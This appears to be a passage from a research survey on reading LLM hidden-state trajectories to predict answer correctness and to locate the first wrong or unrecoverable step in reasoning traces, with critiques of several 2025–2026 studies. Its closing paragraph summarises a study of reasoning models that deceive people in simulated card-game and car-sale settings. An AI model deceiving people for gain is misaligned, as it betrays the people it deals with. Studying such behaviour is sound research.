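Jiang and colleagues also found that total displacement (before dividing by T) grew with trace length, roughly as T^0.82 for right answers and T^0.53 for wrong ones. A straight path would give a power of 1 and a random walk 0.5, so they describe wrong reasoning as a random walk. But they compared different traces of different lengths instead of following each trace as it grew. Long and short traces mostly come from different problems, so the two powers may partly reflect which problems the model solves. Their theory also assumes that successive moves are nearly parallel in correct reasoning (an average cosine of about 1) and nearly perpendicular in wrong reasoning (about 0). The average of about −0.4 that Anderson reported in *The Geometry of Thought* fits neither case, although it comes from the full hidden states.

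The wording of the traces may also explain the link between curvature and correctness. Jiang and colleagues labelled each token "reflection", "exploration" or "certainty" according to whether the model gave the highest logit to a word such as "wait", "but" or "therefore". Exploration led to reflection 37% of the time in wrong traces and 25% in right ones, and this transition had the highest curvature. They call the pattern a "hesitation loop". Counting "wait" and "but" in the text might therefore predict correctness almost as well as curvature does, but the study doesn't include that baseline.

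Adding displacement minus curvature to the reward in reinforcement learning raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 67.8% to 71.2% on GSM8K and from 47.2% to 50.1% on MATH. Correctness was again judged by the final answer, and the added term may have worked partly by favoring shorter traces.

### Effective dimension and early motion

Masoomi and colleagues used effective dimension to predict problem difficulty and a separate set of features to predict correctness. Three Qwen2.5 models each wrote three solutions to 86 MATH problems, half from the easiest level and half from the hardest. For the 7-billion-parameter model, an average of 155 principal components covered 95% of the variance in its states on easy problems, compared with 285 on hard ones. Effective dimension separated easy from hard problems with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the model.

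Length is again a likely explanation, because more tokens can spread over more dimensions and hard problems usually need longer solutions. The gap remained when the researchers left out solutions that had reached the 1,200-token limit, but the remaining solutions could still differ in length. Using only the first 20% of each solution does not remove the difference either, since 20% of a long solution is longer than 20% of a short one.

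To predict correctness, the study used seven features of the path, including its average position, its first and last states, and the mean and spread of its speed. Several of these describe where the path lies more than its shape, and the first state depends almost entirely on the problem. The study reports no results within a single difficulty level, but the calculation applied earlier to David's probe shows how well difficulty alone would predict correctness. The 7-billion-parameter model reached the correct answer in 96% of the easy traces and 48% of the hard ones, so a score based only on difficulty level would have an AUROC of 0.80.

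| Model | Difficulty level alone | Path features, first 20% | Path features, full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 7 billion | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The early features did worse than the difficulty level alone for the middle model. They did better by 0.08 to 0.10 for the other two, which could come from the quality of the reasoning or from finer differences in difficulty. After exactly 64 tokens, where length cannot matter, the AUROCs were 0.88, 0.80 and 0.84. The problem itself is the more likely source, as with David's early predictions.

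### Dimension compared across models

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, asked whether models with lower-dimensional paths reason better. They gave many models general prompts unrelated to the reasoning benchmarks and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states, often finding values below ten. Models with lower values did not consistently score better on the benchmarks, and some scored worse.

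The finding of Ma and colleagues doesn't contradict that of Masoomi and colleagues, because the two studies use different measures and comparisons. Unlike effective dimension, intrinsic dimension counts only the directions in which points vary locally. A coiled wire has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but describing its shape takes three principal components. Ma and colleagues also compared whole models by their benchmark scores, so their finding doesn't show whether a correct trace has a lower dimension than an incorrect one from the same model.

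One proposed score combines intrinsic dimension with a measure of how much information the path carries and with the dimension of the model's vocabulary embeddings. Its rank correlation with benchmark results was above 0.9, but this may largely reflect general differences between older and newer models. The correlation also isn't evidence about individual traces or steps.

### Do the studies agree?

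| Measure | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement divided by length | Vilas and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues | Higher for right answers |
| Total path length | Vilas and colleagues | Lower for right answers |
| Length of the last moves | *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* | Higher for right answers |
| Alignment with the overall displacement | Vilas and colleagues | Higher for right answers |
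| Curvature | Jiang and colleagues | Lower for right answers |
| Effective dimension | Masoomi and colleagues | Higher for hard problems |
| Intrinsic dimension | Ma and colleagues | No consistent relation with model performance |

The results on distance can all be true, even though they appear to contradict each other. A trace with a right answer may have fewer segments, and so a shorter total path, while its last moves are longer than usual. A result for the length of the whole path therefore does not predict the result for a single move.

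No study directly compares the dimension of right and wrong traces. Hard problems have higher-dimensional paths and more wrong answers, which suggests that wrong traces have a higher dimension on average. That difference could disappear among traces of the same problem.

The most serious conflict is over straightness. Vilas and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both associate right answers with straighter paths. But *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* reports that harder problems had more direct paths after correcting for trace length, the reverse of the uncorrected result. The same correction could also reverse the link between straightness and correctness.

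Short paths tend to be more direct by chance, so right traces can look straighter than wrong ones just because they have fewer moves. Suppose right traces make 9 moves and have an average directness of 0.35, while wrong ones make 39 moves and have 0.20. Random paths of the same lengths would have a directness of about 0.33 and 0.16, so the right traces are only 5% more direct than chance, while the wrong ones are 25% more direct. Neither study that links straightness to right answers makes this comparison with random paths, so it is unknown whether real traces behave like this.

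A direct test would compare right and wrong traces of the same problem after the same number of tokens. Vilas and colleagues came closest when they chose among five traces after 2,000 tokens. But their classifier was a random forest, which can treat a high value of a measure as a good sign in one case and a bad sign in another, so its success does not show whether high values of any measure generally go with right or wrong answers.

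## Locating the first wrong step from hidden-state geometry

To locate a mistake, a detector has to score every step, and testing it properly requires step labels. GeoReason, the system in *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026), scores each step and treats the first wrong one as a sudden departure from where hidden states usually lie, and how they usually move, during correct steps. Alvarez and Baheri tested it on ProcessBench and PRM800K, which have human step labels, and on two datasets of factual answers, HaluEval and TruthfulQA.

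### How GeoReason scores a step

GeoReason has two detectors. The "teacher" uses the step labels of the trace it is judging, so it can only serve as a research tool. The "student" is trained partly to imitate the teacher and needs only hidden states to judge a new trace.

Both represent a step by the average of its tokens' final-layer states, h_t. The teacher first takes the *n* steps of the trace that are labelled correct and calculates their mean, m. It then subtracts this mean from every step and divides by the typical spread of the correct steps:

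s² = (sum of ‖h_t − m‖² over the correct steps) / (n × d),

h̃_t = (h_t − m) / s,

where *d* is the number of dimensions. The aim is to remove whatever all steps of a trace share, such as the topic. If the three steps of the shirt trace are again at (0,0), (3,0) and (3,4), the two correct ones have their mean at (1.5, 0), and *s* is 1.06. After centring and scaling, steps 1 and 2 are both 1.41 from the centre, and the wrong step 3 is 4.03 from it.

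The next stage is contrastive principal component analysis (PCA). Unlike ordinary PCA, it looks for directions in which one group of points varies a lot and another varies little. From many labelled traces, the teacher builds the matrix

M = (μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ + C₁ − αC₀,

where μ₁ and C₁ are the mean and covariance of the first wrong steps, and μ₀ and C₀ are those of the correct steps. Later wrong steps also count toward the first group, with a weight of 0.25. The teacher keeps the 16 directions with the largest eigenvalues. Alvarez and Baheri prove that, with α = 1, these directions put first wrong steps as far as possible from correct ones, relative to the distances among the correct steps.

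Within these 16 dimensions, the teacher measures each step's position, its distance from the centre, the length of the latest move, how much that move differs from the previous one, and the cosine between the two. It also averages the squared sizes of recent moves, and of the differences between them, over three steps. A small neural network turns these numbers into the probability that the step is wrong.

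The student is a recurrent network that processes the raw step vectors in both directions, so its score for step 3 can depend on step 4, unlike an ordinary PRM's score. It is trained on the step labels and the teacher's probabilities. Both detectors flag the first step whose score passes a threshold, or classify the trace as error-free if none does.

Alvarez and Baheri also prove a guarantee for a first error at step τ. The chance of locating it is at least

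1 − a − b − (τ − 1) × c,

where *a* is the chance that the scores are badly estimated, *b* is the chance that the first error does not stand out enough, and *c* limits the chance that any one correct step looks suspicious. With values of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.02 and an error at step 6, the guarantee is 0.78. The proof assumes that first errors usually stand out, so only experiments can show whether the guarantee is useful.

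### Results against human step labels

| Detector | AUROC, ProcessBench | AUROC, PRM800K | First-error accuracy, ProcessBench | First-error accuracy, PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (needs the labels) | 0.910 | 0.985 | 68.7% | 88.4% |
| Student | 0.750 | 0.998 | 34.4% | 92.9% |
| Linear probe | 0.678 | 0.913 | 24.4% | 68.8% |
| Attention-based scores | 0.619 | 0.480 | 43.8% | 49.2% |
| Next-token entropy | 0.571 | 0.545 | 46.3% | 43.8% |

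The student ranks steps better than the linear probe on both datasets. But on ProcessBench it locates the first error less often than the entropy baseline, so the claim that both GeoReason models beat the baselines is too strong.

The entropy baseline's 46.3% accuracy is implausibly high for flawed solutions, since its AUROC is barely above chance and position alone can locate less than a quarter of first errors on ProcessBench. The figure probably includes error-free solutions, which a detector gets right by flagging no steps. If so, the baseline may have beaten the student mostly by flagging fewer steps. Separate accuracies for flawed and error-free solutions, as used in ProcessBench's F1, would show whether it did.

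The near-perfect PRM800K results could also come from detecting which step is last. Human labels in PRM800K mostly stop at the first mistake. If the traces in this experiment also stop there, which the paper does not specify, the wrong step in a flawed trace is always the last one. Suppose there are 100 traces of ten steps each, 86 of them flawed, which is close to the share of PRM800K solutions with wrong answers. A detector that always calls the last step wrong finds all 86 wrong steps and falsely flags 14 of the 914 correct ones. Its AUROC is (900 + 7) / 914 ≈ 0.99, and it judges 86% of the traces correctly. The student processes the whole trace in both directions, so it can easily identify the last step.

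The comparison includes no PRM, so it cannot show whether hidden-state geometry is competitive with reading the text.

### What the teacher's labels give away

Centring on the correct steps, as the teacher does, separates correct from wrong steps even when the hidden states contain no information about errors. The teacher's AUROC of 0.910 therefore does not by itself show that ProcessBench errors are strongly reflected in the geometry of the hidden states. Alvarez and Baheri call the teacher a "diagnostic upper bound" on the signal in hidden states, which would imply that the signal is strong and that the student recovers only part of it.

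A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why. Suppose every step vector is independent random noise with the same mean and a variance of σ² in each of *d* dimensions. Each correct step helps to determine the mean, so it pulls the mean toward itself. Its deviation from the mean consists of (1 − 1/n) of its own noise and 1/n of the noise in each of the other n − 1 correct steps. The variance per dimension is therefore

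σ² × [(1 − 1/n)² + (n − 1)/n²] = σ²(1 − 1/n).

A wrong step does not affect the mean, so its variance and the variance of the mean add up to σ²(1 + 1/n). The expected squared distance from the mean is then σ²d(1 − 1/n) for a correct step and σ²d(1 + 1/n) for a wrong one. With three correct steps, the expected squared distance is twice as large for a wrong step as for a correct one.

| Correct steps in the trace | Correct step, squared distance / σ²d | Wrong step, squared distance / σ²d | Ratio | AUROC of distance in 16 dimensions |
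|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.0 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.65 |

The last column assumes normally distributed noise and a detector that uses only distance. The value for three steps matches the teacher's result on ProcessBench by coincidence, since the number of correct steps varies there. If a trace has only one correct step, that step is its own mean and its distance is exactly zero, so distance alone reveals its label.

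The shirt example shows the same effect. If someone labelled step 1 wrong and the other two steps correct, the centre would move to (3, 2), even though the hidden states would stay the same. Step 1 would then be the outlier, at a distance of 2.55, while steps 2 and 3 would both be at 1.41.

Contrastive PCA does not remove this effect. When the data are pure noise, the first wrong steps still vary more than the correct ones after centring, so the method finds a difference and picks the directions with the most noise. The lengths and angles of moves are less affected, because the mean cancels when the teacher subtracts one step from the next, but they still depend on the labels through the scale *s*.

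Correct steps also come before wrong ones in these datasets, and *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* found that hidden states occupy different regions at different step numbers. A late step may therefore be far from the average of the early ones even if it is valid.

One of the paper's results suggests that the teacher detects more than this. After projection, 83.9% of first wrong steps lay more than one standard deviation from the mean of the correct steps, compared with 41.1% of later wrong steps. Neither group is included in that mean, so noise alone would put both equally far from it, and a drift with step number would put the later steps further away. However, the projection is chosen mainly to separate first wrong steps, which could explain part of the difference.

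A placebo test would show how much of the 0.910 AUROC comes from the labels. Researchers could mark a false first error in each error-free solution, at a position copied from a flawed solution of the same length, then train and test the teacher on these false labels. If the teacher still reached an AUROC near 0.91, its result on real errors would not be evidence about reasoning. The result would support a geometric signal only to the extent that the AUROC on real errors exceeded the placebo AUROC.

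A simple fix for the flaw is to centre each step on the mean of the steps before it. In pure noise, the expected squared distance from that mean at step *t* is σ²d(1 + 1/(t − 1)), whether the step is correct or wrong. This version needs no labels at test time, because every step before the first error is correct. If it kept a high AUROC among steps at the same position, it would be better evidence and a usable detector.

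### New models and new datasets

Alvarez and Baheri used three models, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, and trained each detector on one model's hidden states before testing it on all three. The teacher's AUROC was between 0.901 and 0.917 in all nine combinations. The student's was 0.935 to 0.939 on the model it was trained on, but 0.334 to 0.585 on the others, where its first-error accuracy was 27.0% to 35.4%. An AUROC of 0.334 means that, when comparing a correct step with a wrong one, the student gives the correct step the higher error score about two-thirds of the time.

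They conclude that the teacher captures a geometric pattern common to all three models, while the student learns quirks of one model, but neither result is good evidence for this. The centring effect follows from arithmetic, so it would be equally stable across models. The student takes raw coordinates as input, and the 500th number in a Qwen state has no particular relation to the 500th in a Llama state. It would therefore fail even if both models represented errors in the same way but along different axes. A fairer test would first fit a map from one model's space to the other's, using unlabelled text that both models have processed.

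According to the abstract, the theory also predicts the gap between teacher and student. The relevant result is that both make the same decisions if their scores never differ by more than the teacher's smallest distance from the threshold. This is true of any two detectors, and it does not predict when the scores will differ by more than that distance.

The results on new datasets are more informative. Here, training used three of the four datasets, and the test used the fourth:

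| Held-out dataset | Teacher AUROC | Student AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 0.592 | 0.625 |
| PRM800K | 0.690 | 0.513 |
| HaluEval | 0.867 | 0.583 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.913 | 0.514 |

The abstract describes the teacher's transfer as stable, but on ProcessBench its AUROC falls from 0.910 to 0.592, below the student's. This drop also counts against the centring effect as a complete explanation. Wrong steps should be further from the centre in any dataset, so a teacher that relied only on distance from the centre should have kept more of its advantage. The teacher must also have learned something specific to ProcessBench, which may or may not be related to errors.

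HaluEval is a poor test of reasoning. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* leaves it out because people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. Choosing the shorter of two answers picks the correct one 95.9% of the time, and a classifier that only counts words reaches an AUROC of 0.966. GeoReason's teacher and student scored 0.940 and 0.884 on HaluEval. The figures are not strictly comparable because GeoReason splits answers into steps, but a detector without access to hidden states may do just as well.

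### Where a state is and how it changes

Differences in wording can mislead a hidden-state detector on any dataset. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* tries to limit this by using trajectories that run from layer to layer within the model instead of from step to step. Information about wording stays fairly stable across layers, so subtracting one layer's state from the next should remove much of it. But the subtraction also removes the state's location, which may be needed to interpret the change.

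The detector therefore combines three inputs, which the study calls streams:

- The motion stream processes the changes between layers for all tokens, using a recurrent network taken from *Truth as a Trajectory*.
- The region stream takes the answer's last token at six layers and replaces its state with the nearest of 128 learned reference points. This keeps only a rough location.
- The direction stream keeps the direction of each answer token's state at the same six layers, in compressed form, and discards its length.

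To check whether each stream's output carries information about wording, the study tried to predict a numerical summary of each correct answer's text from it. R² is the share of the variation the prediction explains, and a value slightly below zero means the prediction does no better than guessing the average.

| Representation | Numbers in it | R² for wording |
|---|---|---|
| Raw state, averaged over the answer | 4,096 | 0.191 |
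| Raw state, last token | 4,096 | 0.086 |
| Direction stream | 32 | 0.009 |
| Motion stream | 256 | 0.007 |
| Region stream | 32 | −0.003 |

The streams contain much less information about wording than the raw state does, but they have only 32 numbers to its 4,096, so they can hold less information of any kind. Compressing the raw state to 32 numbers would make the comparison fairer. A low R² also doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a single feature that distinguishes wrong answers could be enough to identify the right one while explaining almost none of the variation in wording.

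Transfer to new benchmarks is stronger evidence. The study trained the detector on one of six multiple-choice benchmarks at a time and tested it on the other five, plus two more. The detector picked the right option on unseen benchmarks 71.8% of the time, averaged over the six training benchmarks, compared with 62.9% for the motion stream alone and 57.2% for a linear probe on one layer. Making the motion network up to four times wider did not close the gap, so the gain doesn't come from the full detector's extra parameters.

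The detector did less well on factual questions. In three test sets called FACTOR, each wrong option changes a single fact in a correct text. The full detector beat the probe and the motion stream on all three, but choosing the option the language model gave the highest probability beat the detector by 5 to 14 percentage points. On a fourth set, where the model had to check claims against evidence, the detector was ahead by two points.

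Most of the signal on the reasoning benchmarks came from where the hidden states were. In a version that scored each stream separately, direction alone picked the right answer to 73.2% of ARC-Challenge's school science questions, compared with 59.4% for motion and 75.1% for all three streams together. Motion was the best single stream only on the evidence-checking set. Taking the region and direction inputs from the middle third of the network's layers gave an average of 75.6% on the reasoning benchmarks, compared with 69.5% for the last third. GeoReason uses only the final layer, so it may be missing some of the signal.

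In all of these results, the detector compares complete answers rather than steps. The benchmark supplies the answers, exactly one of which is correct, and the detector picks the one with the highest score. It could choose between $33 and $34 in the shirt problem, but it was not tested on judging a single answer on its own or finding the mistake in step 3.

One could adapt the method to steps by applying it to pairs with the same prefix, one followed by a correct step and the other by a wrong one, as in the pairs that Agrawal and colleagues took from PRM800K. Each pair would share the problem, earlier steps and position, so the main alternative explanations for any difference would be wording and length.

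*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) applies layer-to-layer paths to single steps. It averages the hidden states of a step's tokens at each layer, then compares the paths of steps annotated as factually correct with those of steps annotated as erroneous. These labels record factual accuracy rather than local validity, so a true medical statement could count as correct even if it does not follow from the previous steps.

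### PRM scores and geometry compared directly

A search of preprints found no study that correlates a geometric measure of the reasoning model's path with a PRM's step scores. The search was not exhaustive, so one may exist. Several papers come close, but each lacks a necessary part of the comparison.

Han and colleagues correlated their learned score with an LLM judge's ratings of whole traces. The comparison includes neither a geometric measure nor a PRM's step scores. Among traces with wrong answers, the strongest correlations they highlight were with conciseness and lack of redundancy, at 0.39 to 0.57 for the two models. For these traces, the score may therefore reflect rambling more than invalid steps.

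*Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an internal score, GeoFaith, in place of a PRM and evaluates it on ProcessBench. GeoFaith gives the whole trace a single score, so it cannot locate a wrong step. Its geometric part uses only the hidden state at the end of the last step and measures how uncertain a trained decoder is about that state.

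The other part tracks the model's uncertainty about its final answer from step to step. It penalises sudden jumps, repeated reversals and long flat stretches, including stretches where the uncertainty is already close to zero. It would therefore penalise a model that had almost no uncertainty about its answer of $33 from the first step onward.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) uses distances between the PRM's own representations to make a search less vulnerable to errors in the PRM's scores. Accuracy was 79% with normalised representations and 74% with ordinary distances between unnormalised ones. The choice of distance therefore matters for the search, but the results are not evidence about the states of the model that wrote the solution.

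*Intention Collapse* (2026) suggests that training with a PRM might detectably change a model's hidden states. For example, probes might predict correctness more accurately, and the effective dimension might rise when a problem can be solved in several ways. These predictions concern the effects of training, so confirming them would not show that a model's geometry agrees with a PRM on individual steps.

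The missing study would be easy to run, but a simple correlation could be misleading. Suppose PRM scores and move lengths both fall over a trace, with correlations of −0.5 and −0.6 respectively with step number. If position is the only thing linking them, they will still correlate with each other at (−0.5) × (−0.6) = 0.30. As discussed earlier, the study would therefore need to match steps by position and length, use a PRM from a different model family, and include human labels for some of the steps.

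## Locating the step after which the answer is lost

GeoReason looks for the first wrong step, but the model may correct that mistake later and still reach the right answer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) looks for the step after which the model almost never corrects its mistake. Its reference labels come from rollouts, so the results concern continuation value, not local validity.

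### The best reachable value

For a trace with a wrong answer and T steps, the best reachable value at step *t* is the highest continuation value at that step or any later one:

V\*_t = max(V_t, V_{t+1}, …, V_T).

The unrecoverable step is the first step where V\*_t is 0.1 or less. It comes right after the last prefix with a continuation value above 0.1.

Suppose the shirt trace goes on to a fourth step, "So the customer pays $34", and that only one continuation in twenty corrects the tax after that:

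| Prefix ends with | Continuation value | Best reachable value |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Step 1: the discount is $10 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Step 2: the reduced price is $30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Step 3: tax on $40, total $34 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Step 4: the customer pays $34 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The tax error in step 3 is the first mistake, but the answer becomes unrecoverable only after step 4. A detector that located the tax error perfectly would therefore be one step too early in marking where the answer is lost.

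Taking the maximum over later steps allows for recoveries. If the value fell to 0.05 at one step and a later "Wait" raised it to 0.60, the earlier step would not count as unrecoverable.

Subhnil and colleagues sort wrong-answer traces into three kinds. In a capability gap, the best reachable value is 0.1 or less from the start. In a near miss, the value stays above 0.1 to the end, as it would if the shirt trace stopped at step 3. In a PIT, the value starts above 0.1 and falls to 0.1 or less partway through.

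They sampled 144,000 traces from each of two Qwen3 models on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. They cut the traces at blank lines and merged the pieces until each step had at least 400 tokens, so the whole shirt trace would be shorter than one step. They then sampled eight continuations each from the problem and from roughly every second step, or 16 in places that needed a closer look.

| Kind of failure | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
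|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 53% |
| PIT | 39% | 38% |
| Near miss | 5% | 9% |

The name "capability gap" may be too strong, because each continuation stopped after 4,096 tokens, whereas the original traces could run to about 16,000. A problem the model solves only with long reasoning could therefore look unsolvable.

### What a correctness probe misses

The main probe, called the confidence probe in the paper, is a small transformer that processes the hidden states of layers 23 and 24 step by step and learns to predict whether the final answer is right. It is compared with a text model that uses eleven simple features, such as how often verification or backtracking occurs in the trace, how long the sentences are and where the answer appears. A trace with a wrong answer counts as missed if the probe gives its answer at least a 50% chance of being right.

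| Measure | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for the final answer, probe | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| AUROC for the final answer, text features | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Capability gaps missed | 72% | 80% |
| PITs missed | 71% | 81% |
| Near misses missed | 49% | 47% |

The probe outperforms the text features, but by less than the 0.05 that the team had required in advance. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by about 0.04, so the hidden states contain information that those eleven features lack. A model given the full text might do as well as the probe.

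The high miss rates are partly due to the base rate. About 83% of the larger model's traces have right answers, so a probe that gave every trace a probability of 0.83 would be perfectly calibrated but miss every failure. The difference between PITs and near misses is more informative because it doesn't depend on the cut-off. At the end of a trace, the larger model's probe scored a random PIT higher than a random near miss 76% of the time.

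This is the opposite of what an estimate of continuation value would do. Subhnil and colleagues prove that an ideally trained probe, fitted to final answers at every step, would learn the continuation value if the hidden states keep everything in the prefix that bears on the outcome. By the end of a PIT, the estimated continuation value is at most 0.1, yet the probe usually predicts a right answer. One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that the probe responds to how settled the model is. The model may have settled on a wrong answer by the end of a PIT but still be unsettled at the end of a near miss.

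Differences in length, difficulty, answer position and initial best reachable value explain only part of the result. With those held constant, the 8-billion-parameter model's probe still missed PITs 12.5 percentage points more often than near misses. For the smaller model, the difference was 3.7 points, below the 8-point minimum the team had set in advance.

The combined probe reads the same hidden states but reverses the order, usually scoring near misses above PITs. On wrong-answer traces it learned to predict the rollout success rates, and it gave PITs the higher score only 36% of the time for the smaller model and 40% for the larger one. The reversal follows from this training target, because a near miss by definition ends with a higher success rate than a PIT. The two probes also differ in how they weight steps and in whether they have access to later steps, so the training labels may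 not fully explain the reversal. Low scores from different probes can therefore mean different things, even when the probes use the same layers.

Neither order helps to separate PITs from capability gaps, and the confidence probe missed both about equally often. The team used transcoders to separate them. These are networks that re-express what part of a layer computes as a long list of mostly inactive features. For the larger model, a classifier on these features distinguished the two kinds of problem with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best baseline without hidden states and 0.65 for ordinary hidden states from the same layers. For the smaller model, the gain over the best baseline was 0.049, just under the required 0.05.

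### A rule that only counts steps

Half of the unrecoverable steps come after about 70% of the trace for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one. A sensible guess is therefore a fixed fraction of the way through. The length rule predicts

*t* = round(*f* × (L − 1)),

where L is the number of steps and *f* is a fraction fitted on other problems. With *f* = 0.75, the guess for a 21-step trace is step 15. A guess counts as a hit if it falls within two steps of the labelled one. That is a loose standard, since five steps contain at least 2,000 tokens.

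The pointer probe was trained directly on the labelled steps. Its input is the hidden states of the whole trace, so it can use information from both before and after the answer is lost. On 2,289 PITs from the smaller model, it scored 46.3%, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs.

The zero-of-ten result is weak evidence that the probe is worse than the rule, because all ten runs used the same test traces and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to +1.4 percentage points. The two are better described as tied. That is still a poor result for a trained probe with full access to the trace, since the rule uses no information about the problem, the text or the model.

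Averaging the predictions of five pointer probes beat the rule by 2.6 points (interval 0.2 to 5.0) when training gave extra weight to rarer failure types. With equal weights, the gain was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. So the hidden states probably contain some information about the step beyond length, though little of it reaches the prediction.

For the larger model, the team tested only the value probe, which predicts the success rate at each step. In 40% to 43% of cases, depending on its inputs, the probe located the step after which the answer is lost, compared with 50% for the rule. The paper also reports that the probe's average absolute error was higher than that of always predicting zero. That comparison is harsh because, when most success rates are zero, always predicting zero does well on absolute error even against a forecast that gets every average right.

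The test closest to a geometric measure used no training and scored each step by its distance from the hidden states of correct traces for the same problem. On 76 PITs, its AUROC for picking out the unrecoverable step was near 0.5 at every layer tested. On much larger sets of PITs, at the layers used by the probes, it was 0.55 to 0.56. On those sets, the step's relative position in the trace was a better guide by itself, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74.

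None of these comparisons included a PRM. A PRM trained on rollout labels would be the natural method to compare against, since it predicts continuation value from the text.

Rollouts can find the step without a probe. A search that checked every second step and then narrowed the interval came within two steps of the label in 80.4% of the 818 PITs it was tested on, using an average of 6.6 prefixes per trace. But the search used the same stored rollouts that had defined the labels, so the result shows only that a search can reproduce the labels with fewer prefixes. It doesn't show that fresh rollouts would find the same step.

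### What a prefix cannot determine

A detector that runs while the model is writing also can't determine the best reachable value, because it depends on steps that don't exist yet. Suppose two wrong-answer traces share a prefix with a continuation value of 0.50. In the first, the next step raises the value to 0.90 before a later mistake lowers it. In the second, the value falls at once and never recovers. The best reachable value at the shared prefix is 0.90 in the first trace and 0.50 in the second, so no function of the prefix can return both.

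Subhnil and colleagues prove that, in general, a function of the prefix can recover the exact best reachable value only if that value is the same for all wrong-answer traces that share the prefix. The same holds for the position of the unrecoverable step. Better labels or a different loss function cannot remove this limit.

They have good reasons not to use the proposition to explain their negative results. They did not measure how much the best reachable value varies in practice. Uncertainty about the final answer doesn't imply such variation, because the continuation value could stay at 0.50 through every later step until the model picks an answer. A probe could also predict the average correctly without recovering the exact value. Finally, the pointer probe uses the completed trace, a case the proposition does not cover, and it still only matched the length rule.

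### Noisy labels and misplaced readings

The team suspects the labels are at fault. In the shirt example, suppose someone samples eight independent continuations after step 3 and eight after step 4. Step 4 gets the correct label only if at least one continuation from step 3 succeeds (83%) and all eight from step 4 fail (66%), which happens 55% of the time. With 16 continuations each, a step with only one success no longer counts as recoverable, because 1/16 is below 0.1, and the chance of a correct label rises to 70%.

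A label that is off by one step would still allow a hit, but some errors are larger or change the kind of failure. The paper's "gold" collection of 4B traces used fewer rollouts, four or eight per prefix. Of the 815 PITs that appear in both collections, 84 have a different classification in the broader one, mostly as capability gaps. The best reachable value just before the unrecoverable step is usually already low, so many of these steps mark a small decline across the threshold, and one lucky continuation can change which step gets the label. Nobody knows how high a perfect detector would score against such labels.

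A software error also shifted each reading earlier by up to 512 tokens, so in about half of the traces, the state recorded for the final step belongs to an earlier step. The team did not repeat the experiments with corrected positions. All the results come from one model family on hard mathematics, so they leave open whether a better probe on cleaner data would find the step.

### Early mistakes and late losses

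Mistakes seem to begin much earlier than the losses just described. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, to label segments of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's solutions to competition problems. More than 85% of the changes from a valid segment to an invalid one fell in the first 30% of the trace. Together, these findings might suggest, but do not establish, that models continue for half the trace after a mistake before the answer is lost.

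The two sets of failures are too different to compare directly. Zhu and colleagues also sampled new continuations from the last valid segment, and only a little over 20% of the failed traces had a continuation that reached the right answer. Most of the others would probably count as capability gaps, which have no unrecoverable step partway through. Their traces also grew longer after a mistake, which makes the mistake appear earlier as a share of the trace. A fair comparison would need both labels on the same traces.

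*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that most failed traces have nothing worth keeping. Of 1,068 failures, 32.9% contained a false equation that the system could locate, and about half of those had it in the first step. The paper concludes that at most 16% had a correct prefix before the first error. This is not a true maximum, because a trace with no false equation can also have steps worth keeping, such as the first two in the shirt trace. The repair results are more useful. Telling the model what had gone wrong rescued 18.5% of the failures, compared with 15.1% for a plain retry.

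### Decisive steps in other resampling studies

A step can also matter without being a mistake. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) replaced a sentence with one of different meaning, let the model continue, and compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the original sentence. Sentences that made plans or expressed doubt changed the answers more than calculations did. When the researchers forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, calculations looked most important. A plan may already have determined which calculation follows, but an answer forced right after the plan doesn't show this because the model hasn't done the calculation yet.

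The main analysis covers only 20 traces, all from one model. They averaged 144 sentences each, so sampling 100 continuations per sentence requires about 14,000 per trace. An internal signal that takes less computation, the attention a sentence received from selected parts of the network, correlated only weakly with the sentence's measured effect on later sentences (rank correlation 0.22). Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that inserting edited sentences by hand had small and unstable effects compared with resampling, so hand-editing is not a reliable substitute.

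Internal signals did better in a study of deception. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) placed four reasoning models in simulated settings, such as a card game and a car sale, where they could gain by deceiving someone. They sampled 50 continuations from each prefix they tested and looked for sentences that raised the chance of a deceptive outcome by more than 0.30. These sentences came late, on average 57% to 67% of the way through the trace. Depending on the model, only 16% to 58% of deceptive traces contained one.

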